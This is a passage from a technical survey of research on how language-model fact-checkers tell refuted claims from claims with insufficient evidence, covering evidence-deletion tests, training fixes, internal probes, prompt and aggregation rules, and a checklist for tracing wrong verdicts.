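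Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022). They trained three encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) on FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC, and chose claims that all three labelled correctly with the reference evidence. A program then deleted either a whole sentence from the evidence or an optional part of one, such as a date, number, adjective, adverb or subordinate clause, leaving the rest grammatical. In one example, the claim is that a screenwriter "heavily revised" the script of *Natural Born Killers*. Without the adverb, the evidence shows only that he revised it.

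Deleting words does not always matter, because they may be irrelevant to the claim or repeated elsewhere. Annotators therefore judged 3,000 of the shortened texts, 1,000 for each way the models had responded.

| Models' verdicts after the deletion | Texts that annotators found insufficient |
|---|---|
| All three still decisive | 430 of 1,000 |
| Models disagreed | 823 of 1,000 |
| All three NEI | 972 of 1,000 |

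When all three models switched to NEI, they were almost always right. In the first row, all three missed the omission in 430 texts. The other 570 texts still had enough evidence to settle the claim, so without the annotators, more than half of the row would have been wrongly counted as model failures.

The models noticed missing dates most often (63% of the time) and missing adverbs least often (21%). Missing numbers were also relatively easy to notice, and missing subordinate clauses were hard. These percentages depend on how Atanasova and colleagues sampled the texts, so we can use them to rank the omissions but not to estimate how often a model would notice one in ordinary use. Models found it especially hard to notice when whole sentences were missing from HoVer, where a claim needs several facts. Of the 200 such texts that all three models accepted as sufficient, 156 were insufficient.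 When phrases were deleted from VitaminC, only 49 of the 200 accepted texts were insufficient, perhaps because the models had learned from VitaminC's near-identical pairs to look for small differences.

Atanasova and colleagues suspected that the models were relying on patterns in the claims or on memorised knowledge, so they tested them on the claims with no evidence. BERT trained on HoVer still gave a decisive verdict 36% of the time, but models trained on FEVER or VitaminC did so less than 4% of the time. An empty evidence field is an easy cue for NEI, so this test may miss some reliance on memory. Even so, when only part of the evidence was removed, the remaining text seems to have caused many of the errors. In one case, BERT classified the statement that Celine Dion's album *Unison* "was originally released on 2 April 1990" as support for a claim about which record company had released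 it.

Judging by the annotators' mistakes in a qualification test, leaving out what they already knew was one of the hardest parts of their job, too.

### Deleting whatever the model cites

A language model can name the sentences behind its verdict, which allows a stricter test. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, introduced one called Fact-Ablated Evaluation:

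1. The model reads a claim and a set of numbered sentences, gives a verdict and cites the sentences it relied on.
2. A program deletes the cited sentences.
3. The model judges the same claim against the remaining text and cites sentences again.
4. The program deletes those too, and the cycle continues until there have been four rounds of deletion.

Every claim is either supported or refuted at the start. An ideal verifier labels each claim correctly, cites all the evidence that settles it, and answers "not enough information" (NEI) from the first deletion onwards.

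Let a₀ be the share of claims that the model labels correctly with the full text, and aᵣ the share for which it still gives that original label after r deletions. A high a₀ is good, but a high a₁ or a₄ means that verdicts have outlived their evidence. Deng and colleagues define three measures, all of which are better when higher:

- Immediate sensitivity (IS) = 1 − a₁/a₀
- End-state retention (ER) = 1 − a₄/a₀
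- Ideal offset (IO) = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)/4

(The second name is confusing, since a high score means that the model has retained few of its verdicts.)

Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 claims correctly, and after four successive rounds of deletion it still gives the original label for 40, 20, 10 and 10 of them. Then IS is 1 − 40/80 = 0.50, ER is 1 − 10/80 = 0.875 and IO is 1 − (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10)/4 = 0.80. The model changes half of its correct verdicts when the first citations are deleted, and keeps an eighth of them through all four rounds.

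IO needs careful interpretation because it does not divide by a₀. A model that never changes its verdicts scores 0.10 if it was right 90% of the time at the start, but 0.50 if it was right only half the time. A model that always answers NEI scores a perfect 1.

The table gives IS / ER / IO as percentages for models without fine-tuning. Climate-FEVER contains claims about the climate, and Check-COVID contains claims about Covid-19.

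| Model | FEVER | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | Check-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 55 / 78 / 71 | 63 / 99 / 87 | 75 / 97 / 93 | 66 / 97 / 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 75 / 98 / 91 | 76 / 98 / 92 | 74 / 97 / 94 | 71 / 96 / 89 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67 / 95 / 85 | 74 / 100 / 92 | 80 / 100 / 96 | 69 / 100 / 89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 / 83 / 77 | 62 / 97 / 86 | 55 / 82 / 82 | 53 / 93 / 78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44 / 68 / 63 | 48 / 93 / 76 | 37 / 73 / 71 | 45 / 93 / 74 |

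Llama was the most likely to keep its correct verdicts as evidence was deleted. On FEVER, it kept 56% of them after the first deletion and 32% (about 27% of all claims) after the fourth. Gemini kept less than 2% of its correct verdicts through the last deletion.

Deng and colleagues conclude that current models rely more on memorised knowledge than on the evidence, but their figures do not support this for most of the models. After four rounds, the models had given up more than 90% of their correct verdicts in 15 of the 20 combinations in the table. Four of the five exceptions involve Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, and the other is GPT-4o-mini on FEVER. All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the rates are weak evidence of how the strongest current models behave.

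The tables combine supported and refuted claims, so they do not show whether models that kept their verdict after the evidence was removed made more false refutations or more false supports. Models rarely switched between supported and refuted. The highest rate was 2.98%, for Llama on SciFact, so nearly all the fall in accuracy came from verdicts of NEI.

### When the remaining text still settles the claim

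A model can show low immediate sensitivity without making an error when the text supports the claim in more than one place. Suppose a text contains the sentence "The museum first opened its doors in 1931" and, further down, "In 1981 the museum celebrated fifty years since its opening". If a model cites only the first sentence and the program deletes it, the model should still answer "supported", because the second sentence also establishes the claim. The model makes an error if it then cites the second sentence, the program deletes that too, and it still answers "supported", citing the sentence about the river bank.

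The first deletion often leaves usable evidence in place. On FEVER, the models without fine-tuning cited only 65% to 70% of the reference sentences in their first answer. The reference set may also omit usable sentences, since FEVER's annotators only had to find enough evidence, not all of it. ER is less affected than IS because the program has had four chances to remove the duplicates. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that even then they cannot guarantee that all the decisive evidence is gone.

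The 570 false alarms that Atanasova and colleagues reported show how large the problem can be when nobody reads the remaining text. The proportion of false alarms should be smaller when a program deletes sentences that the model cited, but it still needs measuring. An evaluator could have people read a sample of the cases in which the verdict stayed the same, and count only those in which the remaining text doesn't settle the claim.

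### Training on each claim twice

Deng and colleagues also propose a remedy, Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning (REAL). The model sees each training claim c once with the full set of sentences S, and once with the reference evidence E* removed. In the first case it should give the correct label l* and cite E*. In the second it should answer NEI and cite nothing. The loss is the sum of two terms:

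−log p(l*, E* | c, S) − log p(NEI, ∅ | c, S without E*)

If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 with the evidence and gives NEI a probability of 0.1 without it, the two terms are 0.11 and 2.30 (using natural logarithms). Nearly all of the change to the model in training then comes from the second term, which ordinary fine-tuning on supported and refuted claims does not include.

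Deng and colleagues first had three other language models look for evidence that the annotators had missed, so that the model being trained would not learn to answer NEI when evidence remained. They added to the reference set any sentence that at least two of the three picked, and the program then deleted the whole set.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B on FEVER alone and tested it on all four datasets. The table shows initial accuracy / IS, in per cent.

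| Dataset | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 83 / 44 | 96 / 11 | 96 / 99 |
| SciFact | 83 / 48 | 90 / 10 | 89 / 92 |
| Climate-FEVER | 69 / 37 | 84 / 4 | 75 / 96 |
| Check-COVID | 83 / 45 | 88 / 9 | 89 / 93 |

On FEVER, the model trained with ordinary fine-tuning and the one trained with REAL are equally accurate, but they behave in opposite ways when the evidence is removed. After four deletions, the model with ordinary fine-tuning still gave the original verdict for 86% of all claims. REAL also worked on Qwen2.5-7B, raising that model's IS on FEVER from 60% to 99%.

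The comparison makes REAL look somewhat better than it should. Deng and colleagues left NEI claims out of their data, so the ordinary model never saw an example whose correct answer was NEI. Its collapse follows from the argument about the training loss, since every example with real text pushed the score for NEI down. A fairer baseline would also have been trained on NEI claims with near-miss evidence, like the mixed training sets in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*. Deleting the decisive sentences is at least an easy way to get similar material, because the rest of the document stays on the claim's subject.

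REAL can also make a verifier too reluctant to give a verdict. On Climate-FEVER, it was almost 10 points less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the verdicts it gave up may have been lucky guesses, but the model could have cited evidence for others. Fine-tuning with the enlarged reference set and no deletions produced a correct label with at least one correct citation for 74.9% of the claims, compared with 68.7% for REAL.

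The search for missed evidence helped, and much of the benefit seems to come from showing the model more complete citations. Deng and colleagues argue that the search helps by keeping decisive sentences out of the NEI examples, but on SciFact it raised the share of claims with a correct label and citation from 68.6% to 86.2% even in a model trained without deletions.

Atanasova and colleagues had tried a similar idea four years earlier. They deleted a phrase or sentence from each text and added the shortened text to the training data as an NEI example if two other models agreed that the remaining evidence was insufficient. BERT's macro-F1 on the human-checked deletions rose from 59.5% to 67.2% for FEVER and from 58.5% to 72.9% for VitaminC. Accuracy on the ordinary test sets also improved slightly, so a verifier can learn to notice missing evidence without getting worse at its usual task.

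### Right about the world, wrong about the evidence

In Fact-Ablated Evaluation, aᵣ counts only verdicts that still match the original label after the evidence is removed, so every verdict it counts is correct according to the dataset. Recalling the answer is useful if the task is to find out what is true, but each of these verdicts is an error if the task is to report what the text establishes.

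*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) defines a verifier that, by design, takes only a claim as input and returns a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the claim is true. The verifier may use the model's output probabilities or its internal states. For "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris", a good score might be 0.98. There is no "not enough information" (NEI) label, because the verifier is given no evidence that could be insufficient. A score near 0.5 means that the model is unsure, not that a source lacks the needed information.

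A language model can reach many verdicts from memory when it has no evidence. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, gave Llama-3.1-8B 500 AVeriTeC claims without evidence and told it to use its own knowledge. It answered "not enough evidence" for 235 of them, "refuted" for 133, "supported" for 99 and "conflicting evidence" for 33. The instructions permitted the 265 other verdicts, but all of them would have been errors if the prompt had required the model to judge only the text supplied.

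Bakke and Heggelund compared the verdicts given from memory with those of a full system that searched for evidence. The system answered "refuted" for 81% of the claims refuted from memory, but it also did so for 67% of all claims. The published rates imply that it answered "supported" for only about 38 of the 99 claims judged supported from memory. These results give little reason to trust verdicts from memory, although the system also made mistakes, so its verdicts can't be treated as the truth.

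A model's memory can also influence the search for evidence, before the system reaches a verdict. Bakke and Heggelund studied a system that has a language model write an imaginary fact-checking article and uses it as a search query. When they asked for one article supporting a claim and another refuting it, only 42% of the documents found by either search were found by both. The model sometimes refused to write in favour of claims it apparently judged false, which could bias the search towards refuting evidence. The final verdicts still changed little.

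A model can reasonably judge from memory when someone wants to screen many claims for those worth checking, or has no documents and accepts an unsourced estimate. It needs to judge from the evidence when the verdict comes with a citation, when the question is what a particular contract, court decision or patient record establishes, or when events are too recent for the model to have learned about them. In these cases, a correct verdict with an irrelevant citation is harmful because a reader who trusts it will believe the source contains something it does not.

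Every verifier needs some memorised knowledge, so the labelling rule has to specify K, the background premises that the verifier may use. K includes general knowledge that helps to interpret the evidence, but not a remembered opening date, which would make the evidence unnecessary. Cases between these two are disputed, such as that of the models that used their knowledge of a New York statute to fill a gap in a court decision.

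Models that remember more from training may have more trouble treating missing evidence as missing. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites work by Joren and colleagues on answering questions from retrieved text, in which large models tended to answer instead of abstaining when the text was insufficient. Small models abstained or made mistakes even with sufficient text. In Deng and colleagues' test, however, Qwen2.5-32B gave up unsupported verdicts more readily than the 7-billion-parameter version.

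An evaluator can test a model's memory separately by first asking for a verdict on the claim alone. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) includes such a test, in which models must choose between supported and refuted. This forced choice cannot show whether a model would decline to answer, but it roughly separates the claims a model can judge from memory from those it can't. If deleting evidence leaves verdicts unchanged mainly in the first group, memory is the likely cause. If it leaves them unchanged just as often in the second, the remaining text or the claim's wording is a more likely cause.

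### True, false and neither inside the model

A model might answer "refuted" to a claim it cannot settle, even if its activations (the numbers it computes as it reads) distinguish such claims from ones the evidence contradicts. Researchers look for these distinctions with *probes*, simple classifiers trained on the activations.

Deng and colleagues compared Llama's activations after each deletion with its activations when given only the claim and an instruction to use general knowledge. On three of the four datasets, each deletion moved the activations closer in direction to the claim-only activations. The activations moved less after REAL. Deng and colleagues interpret the movement as a return to memorised knowledge. But deleting evidence also makes the prompt more like the claim alone, so some movement would occur in any model. The change on SciFact was also small, from 0.427 to 0.456 on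 a scale where 1 means the same direction.

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained probes on 16 open models, with about 3 to 15 billion parameters, to separate statements that were true, false or neither. The statements were simple ones about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. The "neither" statements contained invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A program built these names from letter sequences common in real ones, and the researchers removed any they found in databases and word lists or, for places and medicines, with a search engine.

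Most earlier probes learned only to separate true statements from false ones, using the last token of each statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained a separate probe for each of the three classes and had it find the relevant tokens. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", for example, nothing before "Latvia" can make the statement true or false. They first trained a classifier on whole statements, without marking which tokens mattered. They then used it to score every token, and trained a final classifier with the highest-scoring tokens in the decisive part of the sentence as positive examples. Finally, they combined the three probes into one, which abstained unless exactly one label remained plausible.

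The table shows the range of Matthews correlation coefficients across the 16 models. A coefficient of 1 means perfect classification, and 0 means no better than guessing. The two-way probe learned only the labels "true" and "false", and its abstentions counted as "neither".

| Statements | Zero-shot answers | Two-way probe | Three-way probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.00 to 0.82 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
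| Medical uses | 0.02 to 0.52 | 0.48 to 0.60 | 0.83 to 0.88 |
| Word meanings | −0.06 to 0.35 | 0.36 to 0.42 | 0.83 to 0.93 |

The scores for the three-way probe leave out statements on which it abstained. With those included, its averages were 0.96, 0.79 and 0.87. It transferred fairly well to other subjects. A probe trained on word meanings scored 0.90 on cities, although one trained on cities scored only 0.62 on medicines. The two-way probe often confidently classified the invented cities and medicines as true or false.

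In their zero-shot answers, the models tended to overuse one label. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had the best zero-shot score on all three subjects, answered "false" too often. Those extra answers would resemble false refutations if they went to statements about invented cities, but the excess alone does not show which statements received them. The probe did better than the zero-shot answers, which suggests that the models hold information they fail to use. However, the gap overstates how much they fail to use, because the probe learned from thousands of labelled examples and the zero-shot models had none.

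The activation directions that marked "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, so "neither" need not be a halfway point between them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also shifted the activations along the "true" direction, which changed the probability of a sentence's correct ending more than that of a random ending. The model therefore seems to use that direction when it generates text. This experiment did not test whether the model uses the "neither" direction in the same way.

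These results don't show that a model has an internal signal for NEI. The prompts contained no evidence, and "neither" meant that the model could not have learned the answer. If a model learned in training that the museum opened in 1931, and the evidence is only that it stands by the river, the probe should label the 1931 claim "true", while the correct verdict is NEI. The probe may also be detecting unfamiliar names rather than missing knowledge. All three sets of "neither" statements used invented words, so a signal for unfamiliar names would produce much the same scores, even when the probe was trained on one subject and tested on another.

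A test of "not enough information" (NEI) would need true and false claims that the model classifies correctly without evidence, as well as claims unfamiliar to it. Each claim would be paired with supporting, refuting and near-miss evidence. A probe for insufficient evidence would need to identify the near-misses in all three groups of claims. If it worked only for the unfamiliar claims, it would be measuring whether the model had already learned the claim.

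## How prompts, model size and checking rules shift the verdicts

Someone who builds a verifier without training it still chooses the prompt, the model, how many times to ask about each claim, and the rules that a program applies to the answers. Each choice can change how often the system gives a decisive verdict without making it better at telling contrary evidence from missing evidence. A change that prevents false refutations can also cause other errors.

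### A prompt rule about silence

The checking prompt in *LLMpedia* reserves "refuted" for explicit contradictions and uses "insufficient", the paper's name for NEI, when the evidence doesn't address the claim. It includes three examples. In the first, the claim is that a school dates from 1920 and the evidence gives 1850, so the verdict is refuted. In the second, the evidence gives only the school's location and courses, so the verdict is insufficient. In the third, the claim is that the Bauhaus influenced the curriculum, and the evidence is a note that there is no mention of the Bauhaus. This verdict is also insufficient, although a model could easily read the note as a denial.

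Without the rule, claims wrongly labeled refuted could greatly inflate the measured rate of false claims, because missing evidence is much more common than contrary evidence. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, the judge labeled 1.2% of claims refuted and 30.5% insufficient. If it had labeled just 5% of those insufficient claims refuted, the measured share of false claims would have more than doubled, to about 2.7%.

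A program also changes "refuted" to "insufficient" if the model's explanation contains a phrase such as "does not mention". This affected 2.3% of the refuted verdicts. This figure doesn't measure how many false refutations the prompt rule prevented. Some of the changes may also have been mistakes, because the explanation of a sound refutation can contain the phrase, as in "The text does not mention 1920 and gives the year as 1850".

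Even with the rule, "refuted" was the least reliable verdict. A human annotator checked 33 verdicts of each kind against Wikipedia evidence and agreed with 93.9% of the "insufficient" verdicts, 87.9% of the "supported" ones and 81.8% of the "refuted" ones.

In the CROWN-QA tests, a similar rule reduced false refutations in all three models but increased missed refutations in two. Min and colleagues' rule lets a complete source refute a claim by omitting it, which the *LLMpedia* rule forbids.

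Another option is to let the model answer "not clear". Katranidis and Barany concluded in 2024 that this helped only the larger models, but their results only partly support this. GPT-3.5 Turbo did get worse, while Claude 3 Sonnet, the smaller of the two Claude models, made about five fewer errors in 562 judgements. That change is too small to show a benefit, but it gives no reason to withhold the option from small models in general. The experiment also counted "not clear" as false, so it did not test whether the option helps a model separate NEI from refuted.

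Text outside the instructions can affect a model's verdict more than the instructions do. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) measured how often models declined to answer when the evidence was neutral. A confident earlier turn by the assistant lowered this rate by 31.9 percentage points for Gemma. When a user insisted on a claim and asked the model to confirm it, the rate rose by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 points for Qwen3.5, though some models may simply have replied that they couldn't confirm it. Either way, it is safer to keep earlier verdicts and users' opinions out of the text a verifier reads.

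### Larger models and repeated readings

A larger model can do worse than a smaller one on a particular test. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues gave four open-weight models the same 300 AVeriTeC claims with fixed evidence, so the models could not search for more. Each claim usually came with eight passages, which mixed the annotators' answers for that claim with answers on similar topics written for other claims.

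The table shows how many claims of each kind the models labelled correctly. The last row uses the majority verdict from five runs of the 9-billion-parameter model (9B), with the passages in a different order each time.

| Verifier | All 300 | Supported (105) | Refuted (105) | NEI (45) | Conflicting (45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 72 | 74 | 33 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 44 | 73 | 38 | 1 |
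| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 44 | 76 | 36 | 1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 99 | 19 | 38 | 42 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, vote of five | 196 | 74 | 83 | 33 | 6 |

The 27B model answered "not enough information" (NEI) for 151 claims and the 9B model for 93. When the 27B model gave another verdict, it was right slightly more often (81% against 75%). Because it answered NEI more often, it got fewer supported claims right than the 9B model (44 against 72), but it did about as well on refuted ones.

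One claim that the annotators labelled "supported" names two men who went to prison for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The passage describes the crime and the sentence but doesn't give the names. The 9B model answered "supported" and called the missing names a minor gap, while the 27B model answered NEI. The prompt allows "supported" only if the evidence establishes the whole claim, so NEI fits its literal wording better than the annotators' label does. The prompt allows "refuted" if the evidence contradicts just one part of the claim, which may be why the 27B model's extra caution did not reduce the number of correct refutations.

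Pavlíček and colleagues developed the prompt with the 9B model and ran every model in compressed form with reasoning switched off. A prompt written for the 27B model might have closed the gap. The result shows that a builder can't assume larger models are better verifiers, but it doesn't show that they are worse.

Caution did help when the researchers removed the annotators' answers and left only the passages written for other claims. The 9B model still gave a verdict other than NEI for 43 of the 300 claims (14%), and the 27B model for 21 (7%). Most of these verdicts were "refuted" (32 of the 43 and 14 of the 21). Some may have been justified, since a passage written for another claim can still be relevant. Well over half of them matched the original labels, although a match can also come from the model's memory.

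The 27B model was more cautious than the 9B model both with and without the annotated evidence. It made 22 fewer decisions when the evidence was missing. But when the evidence was present, it wrongly answered NEI for 113 claims, compared with 60 for the 9B model.

Other studies find no consistent effect of size. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of tests with questions a model should decline to answer, found almost no difference in average abstention between Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. A carefully written system prompt raised abstention. *Veri-R1* (2025), which trains small models to search for evidence and check claims, reports that larger models tended to do better on supported and refuted claims, while performance on "not enough information" (NEI) claims depended more on training.

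Voting over five readings, with the passages in different orders, got 10 more claims right than a single reading. The 95% interval for the gain in accuracy was 0.3 to 6.7 percentage points. Nearly all the improvement came from refuted claims, and voting recognised no more "not enough information" (NEI) claims. Voting reduces the effect of passage order on the verdict, but it can't remove an error that the model repeats in every order. It also took about five times as many model calls.

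The study also tested a "Tribunal", in which two model calls offer quotations for or against the claim and a third, the auditor, judges what each quotation establishes without knowing which side it was meant to help. A program then derives the verdict. With the 9B model in every role, the Tribunal was right on only 164 claims, mainly because it abstained on 132. The untrained moderator in DebateCV also tended to prefer neutral verdicts. Using the Tribunal's verdict when it was decisive and the single 9B judge's verdict otherwise gave 195 correct answers, about the same as the vote.

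Requiring a genuine quotation does not prevent false refutations. With the annotated evidence withheld, the Tribunal checked the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. One passage, written for an unrelated claim, mentioned a prank website called React 365. Both proposing calls quoted this passage as a refutation and the 9B auditor accepted the quotation, so the verdict was "refuted". The quotation was real but shared only the number with the claim, and a 27B auditor rejected it.

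### Rules that replace the model's verdict

A system can also return NEI when its model did not. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, the same team followed 293 claims from search to final verdict, using a 9B model as the judge. The claims came from FEVER, AVeriTeC and FEVER 2.0, a later set written to mislead verifiers. In the main test, the system searched small collections built from the annotators' evidence, which made the evidence easy to find.

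The judge returned a verdict, its reasoning, and a rating of whether each passage supported or refuted the claim. A program then checked each verdict against four rules and changed it to NEI if it broke any of them.

| Rule | Verdicts changed to NEI | Correct verdicts lost | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive verdict needs a passage that the judge rated the same way, with confidence of at least 0.6 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
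| "Supported" needs the judge's own report that the evidence covers the claim | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Conflicting" needs passages on both sides, and passages on both sides need "conflicting" | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| A claim with a word such as "said" or "declared" needs a second model call to confirm who said what and when | 10 | 7 | 1 |

The other nine changes replaced one wrong verdict with another.

Of the claims labeled supported or refuted, 34 received a final verdict of NEI. For 33 of them, the judge had the complete reference evidence, so a better search would not have added anything that the annotators considered necessary. The judge answered NEI in 15 of these cases. In the other 18, it gave a different verdict and a rule changed it to NEI. Switching off the rules would have fixed only 10 of those 18, because the judge's other eight verdicts were also wrong.

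One FEVER claim denies that Labor Day can honour workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The error arose in four steps:

1. The search returned a sentence stating that the holiday honours exactly those contributions.
2. The judge rated the sentence as refuting the claim, and its written reasoning reached the same conclusion.
3. The judge nevertheless entered "supported" as its verdict.
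4. The program found no supporting passage to match that verdict and changed it to NEI.

The rule prevented a false "supported" verdict but led to a missed refutation. Five of the 18 cases followed this pattern, and in all five the passage ratings implied the correct verdict. When the researchers gave ten judges from eight model families identical evidence, they found 27 such contradictions between ratings and verdicts, and the ratings matched the correct label in 19 of them. Replacing the verdict with the one implied by the ratings would fix many of these errors but not all. Researchers could also ask the judge again, but the study did not test this.

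The rule about reported speech accounted for most of the correct verdicts lost. It applied to a claim about the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County because the claim contained "declared", and to "35% of revenue goes to states" because the program parsed "states" as a verb. Across the AVeriTeC claims, the rules together lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%. Without a record of the verdicts before the rules were applied, these losses would have looked like excessive caution by the model.

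### When the judge wants a stricter proof

The 15 cases in which the judge itself chose NEI are harder to classify as errors. In four of them, the evidence showed that the claim came from a satirical or fabricated news source. The AVeriTeC label was "refuted", but the judge answered that the passages did not show whether the event had happened. The rule about reported speech also overturned two correct refutations that were based on the claim's satirical origin.

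Whether such evidence refutes a claim depends on K, the background premises that a verifier may use. If K includes the premise that stories invented by a satirical site are false, the evidence refutes the claim. Without that premise, the story's origin shows only that the source is no reason to believe it. The *LLMpedia* rule would also give NEI here, because the evidence contains no statement that the event did not happen. A builder who wants "refuted" in these cases should put the premise in the prompt.

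In another case, the claim called *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* a horror film and the evidence called it science fiction. The label is refuted, but a film can be both. By the standard that FEVER applies to occupations and citizenship, the judge's NEI is the better verdict. Four more of the 15 cases required a calculation or a value judgement, such as working out a percentage from two counts. (Claude proposed these categories, and no human independently validated them.)

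The finding that 33 of 34 cases had complete evidence applies only where the evidence is easy to find. When the system searched all of Wikipedia, its main problem on the FEVER and FEVER 2.0 claims was instead that it gave decisive verdicts on NEI claims. Correct verdicts on these 65 claims fell from 49 with the small collections to 14, and nearly all the errors were decisive verdicts. The small collections had nothing on the subject of 39 of the claims, whereas the full Wikipedia had plenty of near-miss evidence. Nobody checked the new verdicts by hand, so some may rest on evidence that FEVER's annotators missed.

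### How sentence scores become a verdict

Some systems use an NLI model to score each retrieved sentence and then combine the scores with a formula. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* shows how the formula alone can remove NEI. For each of five sentences, the model gives probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neutral that add up to 1. The program weights each sentence by its relevance to the claim and adds up the entailment probabilities to get E and the contradiction probabilities to get C. It then computes

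P = E / (E + C)

The verdict is supported if P is at least 0.52 and refuted if P is at most 0.48. A verdict of not enough information (NEI) is possible only between those values. The formula does not include the neutral probability, so even a very high neutral probability can't produce NEI.

In one case, the correct label was NEI and neutral had 97% of the weighted probability. That left 3% for the other two labels, with P = 0.551:

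- Entailment had 0.551 × 3% = 1.65%.
- Contradiction had 0.449 × 3% = 1.35%.

The program answered "supported" because of a difference of 0.3 percentage points. It would have given the same answer if entailment had 55.1%, contradiction 44.9% and neutral 0%.

The formula wrongly led to decisive verdicts on 978 of the 1,025 NEI claims. In 61.5% of these errors, the NLI model had assigned more than 90% of the probability to neutral, meaning that the sentences neither supported nor contradicted the claim, but the program discarded that information.

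The researchers reasonably left out the neutral score, because if one sentence settles a claim and the other four are irrelevant, an average over all five would be mostly neutral. But they chose the formula and the 0.52 threshold on 166 claims, none of which was NEI, and counted every NEI answer as an error. This favours a formula that almost never returns NEI.

One rejected alternative looks more promising for this purpose. It takes the highest entailment score and the highest contradiction score from any single sentence, and answers "not enough information" (NEI) if neither reaches a threshold. One decisive sentence can determine the verdict, and five neutral ones lead to NEI. This rule would still need testing on NEI claims.

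The study also combined the NLI model with a language model and returned a decisive verdict only if both models agreed on it. With Qwen3 8B, this corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overrode 133 correct ones, and macro-F1 fell from 0.794 to 0.739. The published precision and recall imply that wrong refutations fell from about 37 to 19 and correct ones from about 122 to 108. That trade-off might suit a system that must avoid wrong refutations, despite the lower average score. However, all the NEI claims came from one dataset and all the refuted claims from another, so the rule could perform differently on a dataset that contains both kinds of claim.

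### Tracing a wrong verdict

Missed and false refutations can both come from the search, the model, a rule or the label. To find the cause, the builder needs a record of the exact text the model received, its full reply, and the verdict before and after each rule. The checks below start with those that need no new model calls.

1. **Compare the model's verdict with the final one.** If they differ, find the rule or formula that changed it, and check whether the original verdict was correct. Count unreadable replies as failures, so that they don't pass for NEI.
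2. **Compare the verdict with the rest of the reply.** In the Labor Day case, the passage rating and the reasoning both contradict the verdict. For an NLI model, look at the neutral score before the program combines the sentences.
3. **Read the evidence without looking at the verdict.** If a refuted claim received NEI and the text doesn't settle it, the model judged its evidence correctly. Then check whether the decisive passage was missing from the collection, missed by the search or dropped before the model read it. If an NEI claim received "refuted", check that the cited passage concerns the same person, event and period.
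4. **Apply the written labelling rule.** The label may be wrong, or it may depend on a premise that the prompt doesn't allow, as with the satirical stories.
5. **Repeat the request, then reorder the passages.** In the 293-claim study, a second run with identical requests changed 20 verdicts, although the researchers had set the model to avoid random variation. A verdict that changes this easily is weak evidence of a systematic fault.
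6. **Remove the passages that the model cited.** If the remaining text no longer settles the claim but the verdict stays decisive, the model may be relying on memory, on the claim's wording or on a near-miss.
7. **Change the prompt or the model, one at a time.** Test each change on refuted claims with decisive evidence and on NEI claims with near-miss evidence. Include supported claims too, since the 27B model's caution did most of its damage there.

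## What to do with each verdict: correct, search, decline or refer to a person

The passage behind a verdict of refuted often supplies the correction. If a claim says a museum opened in 1931 and the verifier finds the sentence "The museum first opened its doors in 1938", an editor can change the date and cite the source. After a verdict of not enough information (NEI), the editor can search again, tell readers that the available sources don't settle the date, or ask someone at the museum. It may also be sensible to cut the claim, but an NEI verdict doesn't justify calling it false.

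*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) applies the distinction to AI-written memos about companies. One memo put the average customer purchase at $89.11, and the checkers marked this "unverified" because the source documents contained no matching figure. The figure may be right, so an analyst needs another document to check it. Another claim was that the company had not disclosed its comparable sales growth. The checkers marked this "refuted" because the filing does disclose it, and an analyst can correct the claim from the filing. For a third claim, about the number of transactions, the retrieved figure was not an exact match. The checkers found the mismatch too ambiguous to refute the claim and marked it "partially verified", although the claimed figure may be wrong.

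Confusing "refuted" with NEI can do harm either way. Suppose a draft leaflet warns people with kidney disease not to take a certain drug, and the verifier reads a partial list of contraindications (conditions that rule out a drug) that omits kidney disease. If it returns "refuted", an editor may delete a warning that the full label contains. Now suppose the draft calls the drug safe for people with kidney disease, and the verifier reads the full label, which lists the disease as a contraindication. If it returns NEI, the editor may leave a dangerous claim in place while looking for evidence the verifier already had.

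### Choosing the cheapest action

The most probable verdict does not always lead to the best action. Suppose a verifier gives a claim a 0.15 probability of being supported, 0.45 of being refuted and 0.40 of being NEI. The table shows invented penalties for four possible actions.

| Action | If supported | If refuted | If NEI | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say "true" | 0 | 10 | 5 | 6.5 |
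| Say "false" | 10 | 0 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Say "not settled" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Ask a person | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

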